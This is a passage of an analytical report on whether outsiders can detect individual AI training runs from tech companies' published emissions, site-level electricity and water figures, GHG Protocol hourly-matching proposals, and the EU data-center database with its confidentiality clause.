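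If a company has never published its electricity use, an outsider has to estimate it from the company's emissions using another company's ratio. Nobody outside Amazon could check such an estimate for Amazon, which has not published a total, but the method can be tested on Meta, which has. Converting Meta's 2024 emissions with Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ratio gives a figure only 0.3% too low, though partly by luck. Microsoft's fiscal 2024 overlaps Meta's year just as much, and the ratio for that year gives a figure 3% too low. For Meta's 2021 emissions, Microsoft's fiscal 2021 ratio gives a figure that is off by 11%.

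Amazon's water figures imply that its data centers used roughly 89 TWh in 2025. A 3% error in that total would be 2.7 TWh, nearly twice the electricity used by the larger run, and an 11% error would be almost 10 TWh.

A run's location also changes how much it adds to a company's emissions. The smaller run would add about 91,000 tons at Altoona, Iowa, but about 2,400 tons at Meta's site in Luleå, Sweden, where the grid is very clean. An outsider who converted both amounts to electricity using Meta's company-wide average emissions per kilowatt-hour would conclude that the run used about 280 GWh in Iowa and about 8 GWh in Sweden.

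### Microsoft's tenfold jump

In the 2025 fiscal year, Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose from 259,090 to 2,707,428 tons. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* puts the increase at 945%. Microsoft's electricity use rose by 24% over the same period, and its location-based emissions by 21%.

Most of the jump came from a change in purchasing. Until February 2025, Microsoft bought "spot" certificates, its term for unbundled certificates bought from existing projects under short-term deals. It then stopped buying them and left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. It still counted long-term agreements, which it considers more useful for getting new projects built. Melanie Nakagawa, the company's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that the decision raises reported emissions in the near term but does more to expand carbon-free capacity.

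The jump in market-based emissions is also a poor guide to where computing grew. Asia accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, although its electricity use grew by only 1.1 TWh. North America's use grew by 4.3 TWh, more than all the other regions combined, while its market-based emissions fell slightly, from 1,325 to 1,232 tons. The larger example run could have taken place in North America three times that year without raising the region's market-based emissions, provided Microsoft had bought enough clean power.

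Market-based figures for earlier years are misleading in the opposite direction. Between fiscal 2020 and 2022, Microsoft's electricity use rose by 69% while its market-based emissions fell by 37%.

Microsoft's market-based emissions figure evidently doesn't show how much of its electricity was left unmatched by renewables. The fact sheet gives 34.53 TWh of matched renewable electricity, leaving 2.49 TWh unmatched. Dividing the market-based emissions by that remainder gives 1.09 tons per MWh, nearly twice the average for Asia, Microsoft's most carbon-intensive region. The result is probably this high because some of the matched electricity came from markets where it could not reduce reported emissions elsewhere.

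Microsoft also reports 100% "direct renewable electricity" for that year. Like Amazon's renewable percentage, this figure includes the renewable share of ordinary grid power and can't be converted into a load. Including that share is also how Microsoft can report 100% alongside 2.7 million tons of market-based emissions.

### The plan for hourly matching

The GHG Protocol has been revising its Scope 2 guidance since 2022. Its draft proposals keep both methods but tighten the market-based one. Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hourly rather than annually, and the clean power would have to come from a grid that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies could keep matching annually, and a legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

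GHG Protocol explains the reasoning for hourly matching in a second post, also titled *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. A shop that is open day and night can now buy enough solar certificates to claim 100% renewable electricity, even for hours after sunset. Under hourly matching, it would need clean power for those hours too or have to report emissions for them. Supporters think this would make the figures more accurate and reward investment in storage and round-the-clock power. The association of Europe's grid operators backs the idea, and *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* concludes that the benefits outweigh the added complexity.

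The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. According to GHG Protocol, many respondents argued that the market-based method is meant to reflect what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to what the company consumes. Others worried about the cost of data and audits, or thought that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power voluntarily. Some critics wanted the rules to go further and restrict claims to newer projects.

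In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of only the one in the draft. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reported that the group planned to meet in person that September. GHG Protocol is also merging its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the international standard for reporting company emissions. The new Scope 2 rules were originally due in late 2027, but GHG Protocol now plans a public consultation on the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. At the end of 2026, the 2015 rules still apply, and it is uncertain whether hourly matching will become mandatory.

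If it does, the switch to hourly matching could produce more jumps like Microsoft's, because a company that bought the same electricity and certificates would usually report higher market-based emissions. The draft would also make companies use a residual mix or a fossil-fuel rate as the default instead of the grid average.

The proposed changes to location-based accounting would affect the recovery method. Companies would have to use the most precise emission rates that are free, public and from a credible source, so outsiders could look them up. But some companies would switch to rates that vary by hour, and their annual emissions would then depend on when they used the electricity. Suppose the smaller run takes place in a season when the grid emits 0.45 tons per MWh, compared with a yearly average of 0.42. Dividing the run's emissions by the average gives 231 GWh instead of 216, a modest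 error that adds to the others.

### Would companies publish their hourly load?

Hourly matching requires a consumption figure for each of the year's 8,760 hours. If an operator published those figures for a single site, they could make a training run easy to see. The smaller example run would appear as a 100 MW increase lasting 90 days, with its start and end visible to the hour.

However, GHG Protocol treats hourly load as an input to the calculation, and its descriptions of the proposal mention no duty to publish it. The result would still be an annual number of tons. The draft also allows a company without hourly meter readings to estimate its load from a standard profile, and the simplest permitted profile spreads the year's electricity evenly over every hour. The smaller run would then appear as a constant 24.7 MW, as it does in an annual total.

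The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets criteria for companies' climate targets, has already adopted a limited reporting rule. Its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) requires its larger category of companies to report the percentage of their electricity matched with low-carbon power on an hourly basis. The rule covers grid regions where a company uses at least 10 GWh a year, an amount the smaller run would use in 100 hours.

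The SBTi considered requiring some large electricity users to match a rising percentage of their electricity, but dropped the idea after companies raised problems with data and possible harm to power purchase agreements, according to its *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026). NewClimate Institute (2026), a climate research organization, called the lack of a mandatory requirement a missed opportunity, but welcomed an optional program that recognizes companies for matching at least 50% of their electricity until 2030 and more after that.

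The percentage is too vague and reported far too late to help find training runs. Companies report it at the end of a target period, which normally lasts five years. If a five-year period starts on 1 January 2028 and a training run ends that March, the period closes four years and nine months after the run. The SBTi then has to assess the company, and can take another six months to display the result.

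### Google's carbon-free energy scores

Google already makes a similar hourly calculation and publishes a yearly percentage for each grid region where it has data centers. For every hour, it counts the carbon-free power it has under contract, up to the amount its data centers use. Any further electricity comes from the grid, and Google counts the carbon-free share of that as well:

carbon-free energy in an hour = contracted carbon-free supply, up to the load + remaining load × carbon-free share of the grid

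The yearly score is the sum of these amounts divided by the year's total electricity use. Outsiders can use it to judge roughly how well Google's clean power matches its consumption in a region, but not to work out how many megawatt-hours Google consumed or when.

In an invented example, Google's data centers in a region draw a steady 500 MW, its contracts supply 400 MW in every hour, and half of the grid's power is carbon-free, so the score is 90%. Adding the smaller example run, which draws 100 MW for 90 days, lowers the score to 88.1%. The score would fall by about the same amount without the run if the contracted wind and solar farms produced about 5% less than usual. If Google signed another contract, the score might not fall even with the run.

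An outsider who knew the contracted supply and the grid's carbon-free share could calculate the total load from the score. In the example, a score rounded to 88% would place the year's consumption between about 4,550 and 4,670 GWh, a range narrow enough to reveal an extra 216 GWh. However, it would be hard to know the supply accurately enough. A 5% error in the outsider's estimate would shift the calculated consumption by about 230 GWh, more than the run used.

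## Electricity tables for single sites published by Meta and Microsoft

Google's scores are percentages, but Meta and Microsoft publish the megawatt-hours that individual sites use in a year. A single training run stands out more in these figures than in a company-wide total.

### What each table lists

Meta lists every data center it owns once the site is online, however small, and gives annual figures back to 2020. The edition that covers 2024 lists 18 sites, with 15 in the United States and one each in Ireland, Sweden and Denmark. The largest, in Prineville, Oregon, used 1.73 TWh, and the smallest, in Kansas City, used 0.02 TWh. Together the 18 sites used 14.89 TWh, or 81% of Meta's electricity.

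Meta groups its leased data centers in a single row that doesn't show their locations. They used 3.07 TWh in 2024, more than any owned site. Their use grew by 882 GWh that year, enough for four runs of the smaller size. Meta has also been signing deals with cloud companies for more computing capacity in 2026, its finance chief, Susan Li, said in remarks reported by Computer Weekly. If those companies operate the servers, the electricity will not appear in any of Meta's rows.

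Microsoft first published a site table in July 2026. It has 29 rows and covers only the year from July 2024 to June 2025. This selection includes the two largest rows and one of the smallest.

| Microsoft location | Electricity use | Average load | Smaller run compared with the year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 TWh | 355 MW | 7% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2.15 TWh | 246 MW | 10% |
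| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 TWh | 164 MW | 15% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1.31 TWh | 149 MW | 17% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.95 TWh | 109 MW | 23% |
| Busan, South Korea | 0.20 TWh | 22 MW | 110% |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 0.01 TWh | 1.3 MW | about 18 times |

Each row covers a metropolitan area or regional cluster, not a single campus. The Des Moines figure, for example, combines all the data centers Microsoft owns in the area where OpenAI trained GPT-4.

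The 29 rows add up to 15.93 TWh, 43% of Microsoft's electricity. The table leaves out leased data centers, which probably account for most of the rest. According to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026), leasing is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy, so the table may cover a smaller share in future.

Coverage is best in the United States, where the rows add up to 11.68 TWh. The total for North America is 20.90 TWh, and the remaining 9.2 TWh could include the electricity for six runs of the larger size. In Asia, the rows cover only about 13% of Microsoft's electricity.

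Microsoft also leaves out some very small locations and the electricity used in commissioning, which is the testing of new equipment before it enters service. The small locations hardly matter here because together they account for less than 1% of the electricity used by Microsoft's owned data centers, or about 160 GWh, and even the smaller run would use more than all of them combined. Leaving out commissioning matters more at a new AI site, where testing thousands of chips at full power can use a lot of electricity.

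Deloitte did not review the table. Some of its figures may be estimates based on a site's capacity, and a training run would not change those estimates.

### Ruling a site out

Even a single year's figure can rule out a site as the location of a run, because a run can't use more electricity than the site that hosts it. The larger example run uses 1,440 GWh. Only two of Meta's 18 sites, Prineville (1,728 GWh) and Altoona (1,585 GWh), used more than that in all of 2024. The run is unlikely to have taken place at either, since it would have left only 288 GWh at Prineville or 145 GWh at Altoona for everything else the site did that year.

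In Microsoft's table, only Boydton, Des Moines and San Antonio used more electricity than the larger run would, and San Antonio did so by less than 1 GWh. Sixteen of the 29 locations used less than the smaller run would.

This reasoning applies only to a run that took place entirely within the reporting year, at one location, in data centers that the table covers. A developer could have split the smaller run between two of the sixteen locations or done it in a rented building nearby.

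### Testing the smaller run against Meta's changes

To detect a run that took place, an outsider has to estimate how much electricity the site would have used without it. Meta's table has four earlier years for comparison, but Microsoft's has none.

The simplest prediction is that a site will use as much electricity as it did the year before. Under that prediction, the smaller run, which would add 216 GWh, is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes. Between 2023 and 2024, electricity use fell by 272 GWh at New Albany, Ohio, and rose by 353 GWh at Prineville. Use rose by more than 216 GWh at six sites, and by 215.8 GWh at a seventh, in Stanton Springs, Georgia.

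An outsider could make a better prediction by assuming that each site adds as many gigawatt-hours as it did the year before. The last column below shows how far the 2024 figures were from that prediction.

| Meta site | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Difference from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | 1,375 GWh | 1,728 GWh | +353 GWh | −40 GWh |
| Altoona, Iowa | 1,243 GWh | 1,585 GWh | +342 GWh | +142 GWh |
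| Stanton Springs, Georgia | 969 GWh | 1,184 GWh | +216 GWh | −116 GWh |
| Clonee, Ireland | 954 GWh | 1,077 GWh | +123 GWh | −162 GWh |
| Fort Worth, Texas | 1,030 GWh | 1,109 GWh | +79 GWh | +9 GWh |
| New Albany, Ohio | 793 GWh | 521 GWh | −272 GWh | −362 GWh |

Sixteen sites have enough history for this test in both 2023 and 2024, which gives 32 predictions. Only three were wrong by more than 216 GWh, so the smaller run would pass the visibility test at most sites if all its electricity were extra. It would be much easier to detect there than in any company-wide total.

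But it would still be hard to pick out. Two of the three large errors were increases, at Clonee and Prineville in 2023. An outsider who suspected a run whenever a site exceeded its trend by 216 GWh would have flagged one site a year on average, and the table doesn't show whether Meta trained a model there or just installed more servers. A run could also go unnoticed at a site whose electricity use was growing more slowly than expected. If the smaller run had added 216 GWh at Clonee in 2024, the site's use that year would have been only 54 GWh above its trend.

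Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, reports that Meta's electricity use rose by 35% in 2025. That is about 6.4 TWh, twice the increase of the year before. If the owned sites shared in that growth, electricity use at many of them probably changed by more than the smaller run's 216 GWh.

The larger run would be much easier to see. Its 1,440 GWh is more than three times the largest annual increase at any site in Meta's table, which was 421 GWh at Stanton Springs in 2022.

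### Why a jump shows new equipment

A run of either size needs many chips, which normally stay in use after the run ends. Suppose Meta installs new chips that draw 100 MW at a site and starts using them on 1 January. They spend 90 days on the smaller example run and the rest of the year answering users' requests, at about the same average power. The site's annual electricity use rises by 876 GWh, and the run accounts for about a quarter of that. The increase would have been the same if the chips had spent the whole year answering requests.

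A jump in a site's electricity use is good evidence that the company started running a lot of new equipment there, but weak evidence of what the equipment did. Meta also uses AI to rank posts and choose advertisements, so new chips may be doing that instead of training a model. Several of its fastest-growing sites were new. Electricity use at the Gallatin, Tennessee, site rose from 6 GWh in 2022 to 117 GWh in 2023 and 360 GWh in 2024, as one would expect of a data center filling up with servers.

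Decreases are just as hard to interpret. Meta's footnotes don't explain why New Albany's consumption fell by a third. The company may have emptied some buildings to refit them, or moved work elsewhere. If it had also trained a model there that year, the drop could have completely hidden the electricity used for training.

### Campuses built mainly for training

The objection is weaker for a campus used almost entirely to train models. If outsiders know a site's purpose from other sources, a jump in its electricity use suggests that training took place there.

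A campus's annual electricity figure would still not isolate a single run. A campus that draws 500 MW all year uses 4,380 GWh, which could have powered three runs of the larger size one after another or dozens of smaller ones. The annual figure is most informative when a campus opens shortly before the reporting year ends, because there is time for only one long run.

Microsoft's Fairwater data centers come close to this kind of campus. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as built to excel at "training and running new AI models". They are meant to run one job on hundreds of thousands of chips.

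However, running models is inference, so even this description covers two kinds of work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company designed Fairwater for "fungibility", meaning that it can switch the same chips between AI workloads. Training has also come to involve several jobs. After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it, train it further by trial and error, and use models to generate more training data. Each of these jobs uses electricity at the same site.

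Besides OpenAI and Microsoft, the Atlanta site may serve Mistral AI and xAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Microsoft has also connected the Fairwater sites with a dedicated fiber network so that several of them can work on one training run. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, says the largest models now need more than one data center. A single run could therefore add to both the Atlanta and the Wisconsin figures.

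### The Atlanta row in the next report

Atlanta is a useful test because Microsoft's owned data centers there used little electricity before the Fairwater site began operating in October 2025. They used 11,718 MWh in the year to June 2025, which the smaller example run would use in less than five days.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the first two buildings were operating by 14 October 2025, with 321 MW of power for computing equipment. Two more were operating by 14 June 2026, bringing the total to 636 MW. Microsoft's next reporting year ended on 30 June 2026, so at full power the computing equipment would have used:

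321 MW × 243 days × 24 hours + 636 MW × 17 days × 24 hours ≈ 2,130 GWh

Cooling and other overhead increase this figure, but data centers rarely run at full power. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility's capacity is 20 to 50% higher than its computing equipment's, and that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity. By these estimates, the Atlanta site would have used between 1.5 and 2.6 TWh in the reporting year, at least 130 times the total in the Atlanta row a year earlier.

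But this electricity may never appear in the row, because Microsoft's table covers only data centers that the company owns. According to Epoch AI, the developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta and Microsoft is the tenant. If Microsoft treats the site as leased, it will include the electricity in its company total without giving a location.

Sources also disagree about where the site is. Epoch AI places it in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, while Rough Draft Atlanta (2025) places it in South Fulton County, near Palmetto. Epoch AI is probably more reliable here because it has tracked the construction of individual buildings in satellite images. If Rough Draft Atlanta is right, Epoch AI may have been watching a different campus, and its account of who built the site may not apply.

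Microsoft will probably publish the next table in July 2027. An increase of around 2 TWh in the Atlanta row would suggest that the table includes Fairwater. If the row stays close to 12 GWh, Microsoft most likely counts Fairwater as leased, since the site has almost certainly been operating.

Even a large increase would not reveal a particular run. The site operated for 260 days of the reporting year, long enough for two of the larger runs, one after the other, although the first would have needed more power than the site had until June. The smaller run would account for 8 to 14% of the estimated total, which is well within the estimate's uncertainty. According to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft did not comment on the site's annual electricity use when it announced the opening.

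The Fairwater site in Wisconsin may eventually be a better test, if Microsoft lists it as an owned data center. Epoch AI (2026) expects the site to have 2,263 MW of power for computing equipment in 2028. At an average of 70% of that capacity, the equipment would use about 13.9 TWh a year, nearly as much as all 29 rows of Microsoft's current table combined. The larger run would use only about a tenth of that 13.9 TWh.

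Neither company's table covers the three largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026. They are New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic; SpaceXAI's Colossus 2; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

### Google, Amazon and the limits of water figures

Google and Amazon don't publish electricity use by site, and neither has said much about why. Commercial secrecy is a likely reason. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren, a company that appears to be Google described most terms of its utility contracts as confidential and said that keeping prices secret protects competition. That may not explain why it withholds a site's annual electricity use.

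Similar concerns once kept Google's water use secret. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures for Google's local data centers, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city released them the following year, and Google has since published water use for individual data-center locations.

Google also publishes some efficiency and clean-energy figures by site. Its data center in Mesa, Arizona, for example, runs on 86% clean electricity, according to Axios. Like Amazon's ratios, these figures don't show how much electricity a site uses.

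Amazon publishes fact sheets for individual states. AWS's *Investing in Oregon* (2026) estimates that the company's data-center investment in eastern Oregon supports 9,500 jobs, and mentions a pledge to pay the full cost of the electricity its data centers use.

Water figures are more promising because they are amounts. Meta publishes both the water and the electricity use of its sites, so they can serve as a test of the water method that gave a rough total for Amazon. Meta's data centers used an average of 0.19 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2024 and had an average PUE of 1.08, so the estimate is:

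electricity used by the site = water withdrawn ÷ 0.19 liters per kWh × 1.08

| Meta site, 2024 | Water withdrawn | Estimated electricity | Actual electricity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | 328 million liters | 1,864 GWh | 1,728 GWh | +8% |
| Altoona, Iowa | 242 million liters | 1,376 GWh | 1,585 GWh | −13% |
| Odense, Denmark | 292 million liters | 1,660 GWh | 569 GWh | +192% |
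| Clonee, Ireland | 571 million liters | 3,246 GWh | 1,077 GWh | +201% |
| Forest City, North Carolina | 16 million liters | 91 GWh | 536 GWh | −83% |

The method's estimate is three times the actual figure at Clonee and just over a sixth of the actual figure at Forest City. Even at Altoona, where the estimate is fairly accurate, the error is 210 GWh, almost as much electricity as the smaller run would use.

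Estimating a site's electricity use from its water use is unreliable even when the estimate uses the site's own history. At New Albany, water use rose by 19% in 2024 while electricity use fell by 34%. An outsider who applied the previous year's ratio of water to electricity would have estimated 947 GWh, but the site used 521 GWh.

Microsoft's sites differ even more. Its Phoenix data centers withdrew about 1 liter of water per kilowatt-hour, while those in Dublin withdrew about 0.014 liters, roughly 75 times less. Climate and cooling technology explain much of the difference. Some data centers cool equipment by evaporating water, and they need more of it in hot weather. Others rely mainly on outside air or sealed systems that reuse the same liquid.

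When Microsoft has no water bill or meter reading for a site, it estimates water use from the site's electricity use and type of cooling. An outsider could work backward from this estimate to the electricity figure Microsoft used, but only if they knew the ratio Microsoft applied.

Water data will probably be even less useful for studying individual workloads at the newest AI sites. Fairwater Atlanta's cooling system is initially filled with as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and Microsoft replaces the water only when its chemistry requires it, so training a model there would barely change the site's water use.

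### How late the site figures arrive

Meta and Microsoft publish their site tables with their annual reports, so the detailed figures appear at the same time as the company total. The table gives the shortest and longest publication delays.

| Report | Period covered | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2024 report | January to December 2023 | 28 August 2024 | 8 to 20 months |
| Meta's 2025 report | January to December 2024 | 12 September 2025 | 8 to 20 months |
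| Meta's 2026 report | January to December 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 11 to 23 months |
| Microsoft's 2026 report | July 2024 to June 2025 | 9 July 2026 | 12 to 24 months |

Meta has published later each year. Its 2024 report came out in August, its 2025 report in September and its 2026 report in November.

Microsoft's table comes out even later. Smith and Nakagawa (2026) announced the latest report in *Responsibly building the AI future*, more than a year after the reporting period ended.

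## The EU database of data centers and its confidentiality rule

Meta and Microsoft voluntarily publish electricity figures for their sites. EU law requires operators of all but the smallest data centers to report similar figures every year to a European Commission database. Regulators can read the entry for each data center, but everyone else can see only totals and averages.

### The legal basis

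The duty to report comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive (EED), which the EU adopted in 2023. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. Article 12 requires member states to make data-center owners and operators publish the information listed in Annex VII, which covers energy consumption, power utilization, temperature settings, waste heat, water and renewable energy. It exempts information that EU or national law protects as a trade secret or as confidential. It also requires the Commission to set up a European database and make it public in aggregated form. Article 33 allows the Commission to write detailed rules for rating how sustainable data centers are.

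The Commission used this power in March 2024 to adopt *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments can block a delegated regulation but not rewrite it. This one applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, which is the combined rated demand of their servers, storage and network equipment. At a PUE of 1.1, the computers in the smaller example run draw about 91 MW, so a developer would have to spread the run over more than 180 sites to keep each one below the threshold.

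Each data center's operator reports to the database. In a colocation data center, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the operator reports the energy used by those servers as well as by its own cooling. The database should therefore include the leased data centers that Meta and Microsoft leave out of their site figures. Each data center needs its own entry, even on a shared campus. This is more detailed than Microsoft's table, which combines all the data centers the company owns in the Dublin area into one row.

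Operators report figures for the previous calendar year by 15 May. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024. Member states can collect the reports through national schemes and pass them on to the European database. Where there is no national scheme, operators report directly to the database.

### What an entry contains

The table compares what regulators hold with what the regulation makes public.

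| | Regulators | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | Each data center's figure for the year | Totals for each country and the EU |
| Energy used by IT equipment | Each data center's figure for the year | No total, only average PUE |
| Installed IT power | Each data center's average for the year | Totals for each country and the EU |
| Identity | Owner, operator and municipality | Number of reporting data centers |
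| Energy used for AI or training | Nothing | Nothing |

Total energy includes fuel as well as electricity, and operators measure it where the supply enters the data center. They normally measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that protect servers from power cuts. Meters there could record the hourly load, but operators only have to report the annual sum.

The database has no field that separates AI from other computing, or training from inference. The "type" field only shows whether an operator runs the data center for its own needs or for customers, and an entry doesn't name the customers. If OpenAI trained a model in a data center that another company operated, the regulator would see how much electricity the data center used but not OpenAI's name.

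Operators also report how much data enters and leaves each data center in a year. Heavy electricity use with little outgoing data might equally suggest a training run, in which chips exchange most of their data inside the building, or a chatbot, whose text takes up very little space. The European Commission's *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), a draft revision from March, proposed dropping the traffic figures, partly because some operators had trouble reporting them. Another field gives the servers' computing capacity, but the score comes from a benchmark for general-purpose servers and probably reveals little about AI chips.

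Installed power is more useful, because a regulator can compare it with the energy used:

average utilization = IT energy ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours)

Suppose a site has 200 MW of installed IT power in two successive years, and its IT energy rises from 1,000 to 1,196 GWh. The increase is about what the smaller example run would add, and it raises utilization from 57% to 68%. The regulator can tell that the existing equipment was used more heavily, which can't be determined from Meta's site table, but not whether the extra work was training. If installed power had risen too, new equipment would be the likelier explanation.

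### What the public totals could reveal

The European Commission publishes the aggregated figures on an online dashboard. For each country, the regulation calls for totals for energy use, water use and installed power, as well as average efficiency. It also calls for averages by type and size of data center, but only for groups of at least three data centers.

The national totals have no such minimum. In a country where only one data center reported, the national total would be that data center's energy use. If two reported and one of them was Meta's, anyone could subtract the electricity figure Meta publishes and get a good estimate for the other.

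Most national totals cover too many data centers for this, and the EU total covers far more. The Commission puts the electricity use of all EU data centers at 68 TWh in 2024, according to *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026). The smaller run would use 0.3% of that and the larger run 2.1%. The projection for 2030 is 114 TWh, which implies average growth of about 7.7 TWh a year, enough for five runs of the larger size.

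### How many data centers report

The public totals also depend on how many operators comply. According to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, about 770 data centers, 36% of those eligible, had reported by April 2026. The Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. These numbers probably come from the first reporting round, the only one for which the Commission's overview page lists an analysis. They imply that about 2,140 data centers were eligible. If the unreliable data were spread evenly, regulators had usable figures for only about 29% of eligible data centers.

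Mereu writes, citing an anonymous Commission official, that only half of the 770 data centers required to report in 2026 did so. But Schmidt and Joyner give 770 as the number that did report. If Mereu's version is right, about 385 data centers reported in 2026. If the official meant half of all eligible data centers, about 1,070 did. The higher number seems more plausible, because 770 data centers can't have been both 36% of the eligible ones and all of them. Even so, regulators would have had no entry for half of the eligible data centers.

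The largest operators may be more likely to report, since they already collect such data for their sustainability reports. That would make the gaps less serious for training runs, but the public figures don't show who reported.

Changes in the reporting rate can also look like changes in electricity use. If a country's data centers use 5 TWh a year and the share of that energy covered by reports rises from 36% to 50%, the published total rises by 700 GWh, more than three times the energy of the smaller run, even though no data center has used more electricity. The dashboard gives the number of reporting data centers, which helps outsiders correct for this, but they would have to guess the size of the newly reporting ones.

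Data quality may improve, because the March 2026 draft would add automatic checks that warn operators about likely errors. At a later review, the Commission would also consider partial certification or auditing of the data.

### How the confidentiality clause came about

Article 5 of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classes this information as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents and environmental information, to prevent anyone from obtaining it through a freedom of information request.

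According to Schmidt and Joyner, the European Commission's first draft, *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (December 2023), provided for publication in aggregated form but didn't include this clause. In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same new article in their comments to the Commission. The final text in March included it almost word for word.

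AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on joint research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, compares the passages. It finds similar copying in one of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's reasoning. In early 2025, a year after the regulation's adoption, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the data confidential.

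Investigate Europe published its findings in April 2026. On 19 May, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, calling the clause "unlawful" and asking Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall to delete it. The Commission was already revising the regulation, and the signatories wanted the clause removed before the revision was final (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

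### The arguments over secrecy

DigitalEurope said it was concerned that competitors and non-governmental organizations would use access requests to get data from the Commission's database. Competitors could compare a colocation company's energy use with its installed power to estimate how full its buildings were and how fast it was filling them.

Schmidt and Joyner cite sources close to the matter who say the Commission worries that operators might stop reporting if the figures for each data center became public. Officially, the Commission maintains that confidentiality was always part of its proposal. An official who spoke anonymously added that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text that reflected them. Microsoft says it supports greater transparency but wants to protect confidential business information.

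Most operators have so far failed to report even though the confidentiality clause guaranteed secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with the worry that publication would discourage reporting. Publication might have made compliance even worse, but reporting is a legal duty that member states could enforce.

Microsoft has also weakened the commercial argument for secrecy by publishing the combined annual electricity use of its Dublin data centers. Some in the industry want disclosure. The Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA) asked the Commission to release detailed environmental data so that researchers and campaigners could use them.

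Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, objects to presuming that all the data are confidential. She thinks authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

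AlgorithmWatch separately argues that a delegated regulation should not contradict the directive it implements, and that the EED makes publication the default, with secrecy as an exception.

The Commission can reply that the EED protects trade secrets and opens the database to the public only in aggregated form. That is a good reason to keep individual entries off the dashboard, but a weaker one for refusing every access request, because the EED protects only information that is actually confidential. A building's annual electricity use may be sensitive if it reveals one customer's business. It seems less sensitive if the operator already publishes it, but the clause applies equally to both cases.

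The confidentiality clause binds governments and the Commission, so operators can still publish their own figures. The Netherlands also publishes data-center reports through its national scheme.

### The labels due in August 2027

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission adopted the revision as the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It gives each reporting data center an electronic label similar to the energy labels on refrigerators. The database must generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, using figures for 2026.

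CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports that the labels grade PUE and water use per kilowatt-hour of IT energy from A to G. They also show the data center's location and size category, and whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid or is ready to supply waste heat to others. The public will therefore get its first official EU-wide list of individual data centers, though it will cover only those that report.

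The labels also cover energy sources, but Mereu notes that data centers can offset fossil power with annual green certificates, the same weakness as in market-based emissions. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 draft by the law firm Linklaters, describes a separate, stricter indicator that covers certificates from new projects and takes into account when the energy was generated.

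Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the regulation before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period should have ended around 21 November 2026, unless either institution asked for more time. As of early December, it is unclear whether the regulation has formally passed this stage.

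The adopted version probably keeps the confidentiality clause, with an exception for the labels. The March draft kept the clause but allowed the Commission to publish the information on the labels "in the form in which it appears on the label". Linklaters lists no change to confidentiality among the main changes in the July draft. The labels CircleID describes in the adopted version contain grades and categories but no figure for electricity use.

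Operators had concerns about confidentiality even with the labels, according to the data-center research firm Uptime Institute (2025).

### Why a PUE grade does not reveal electricity use

PUE is a ratio of two amounts of energy, so it stays the same if both grow in proportion. A data center that uses 112 GWh in total, 100 GWh of it for computing equipment, has a PUE of 1.12. So does one that uses 2,240 GWh in total, 2,000 GWh of it for computing. Both get an A, the rating for any PUE up to 1.15.

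Adding a training run barely changes the ratio. Suppose a site uses 896 GWh a year, of which 800 GWh goes to computing, for a PUE of 1.12. At a PUE of 1.1, the smaller example run adds 216 GWh in total and 196.4 GWh of computing:

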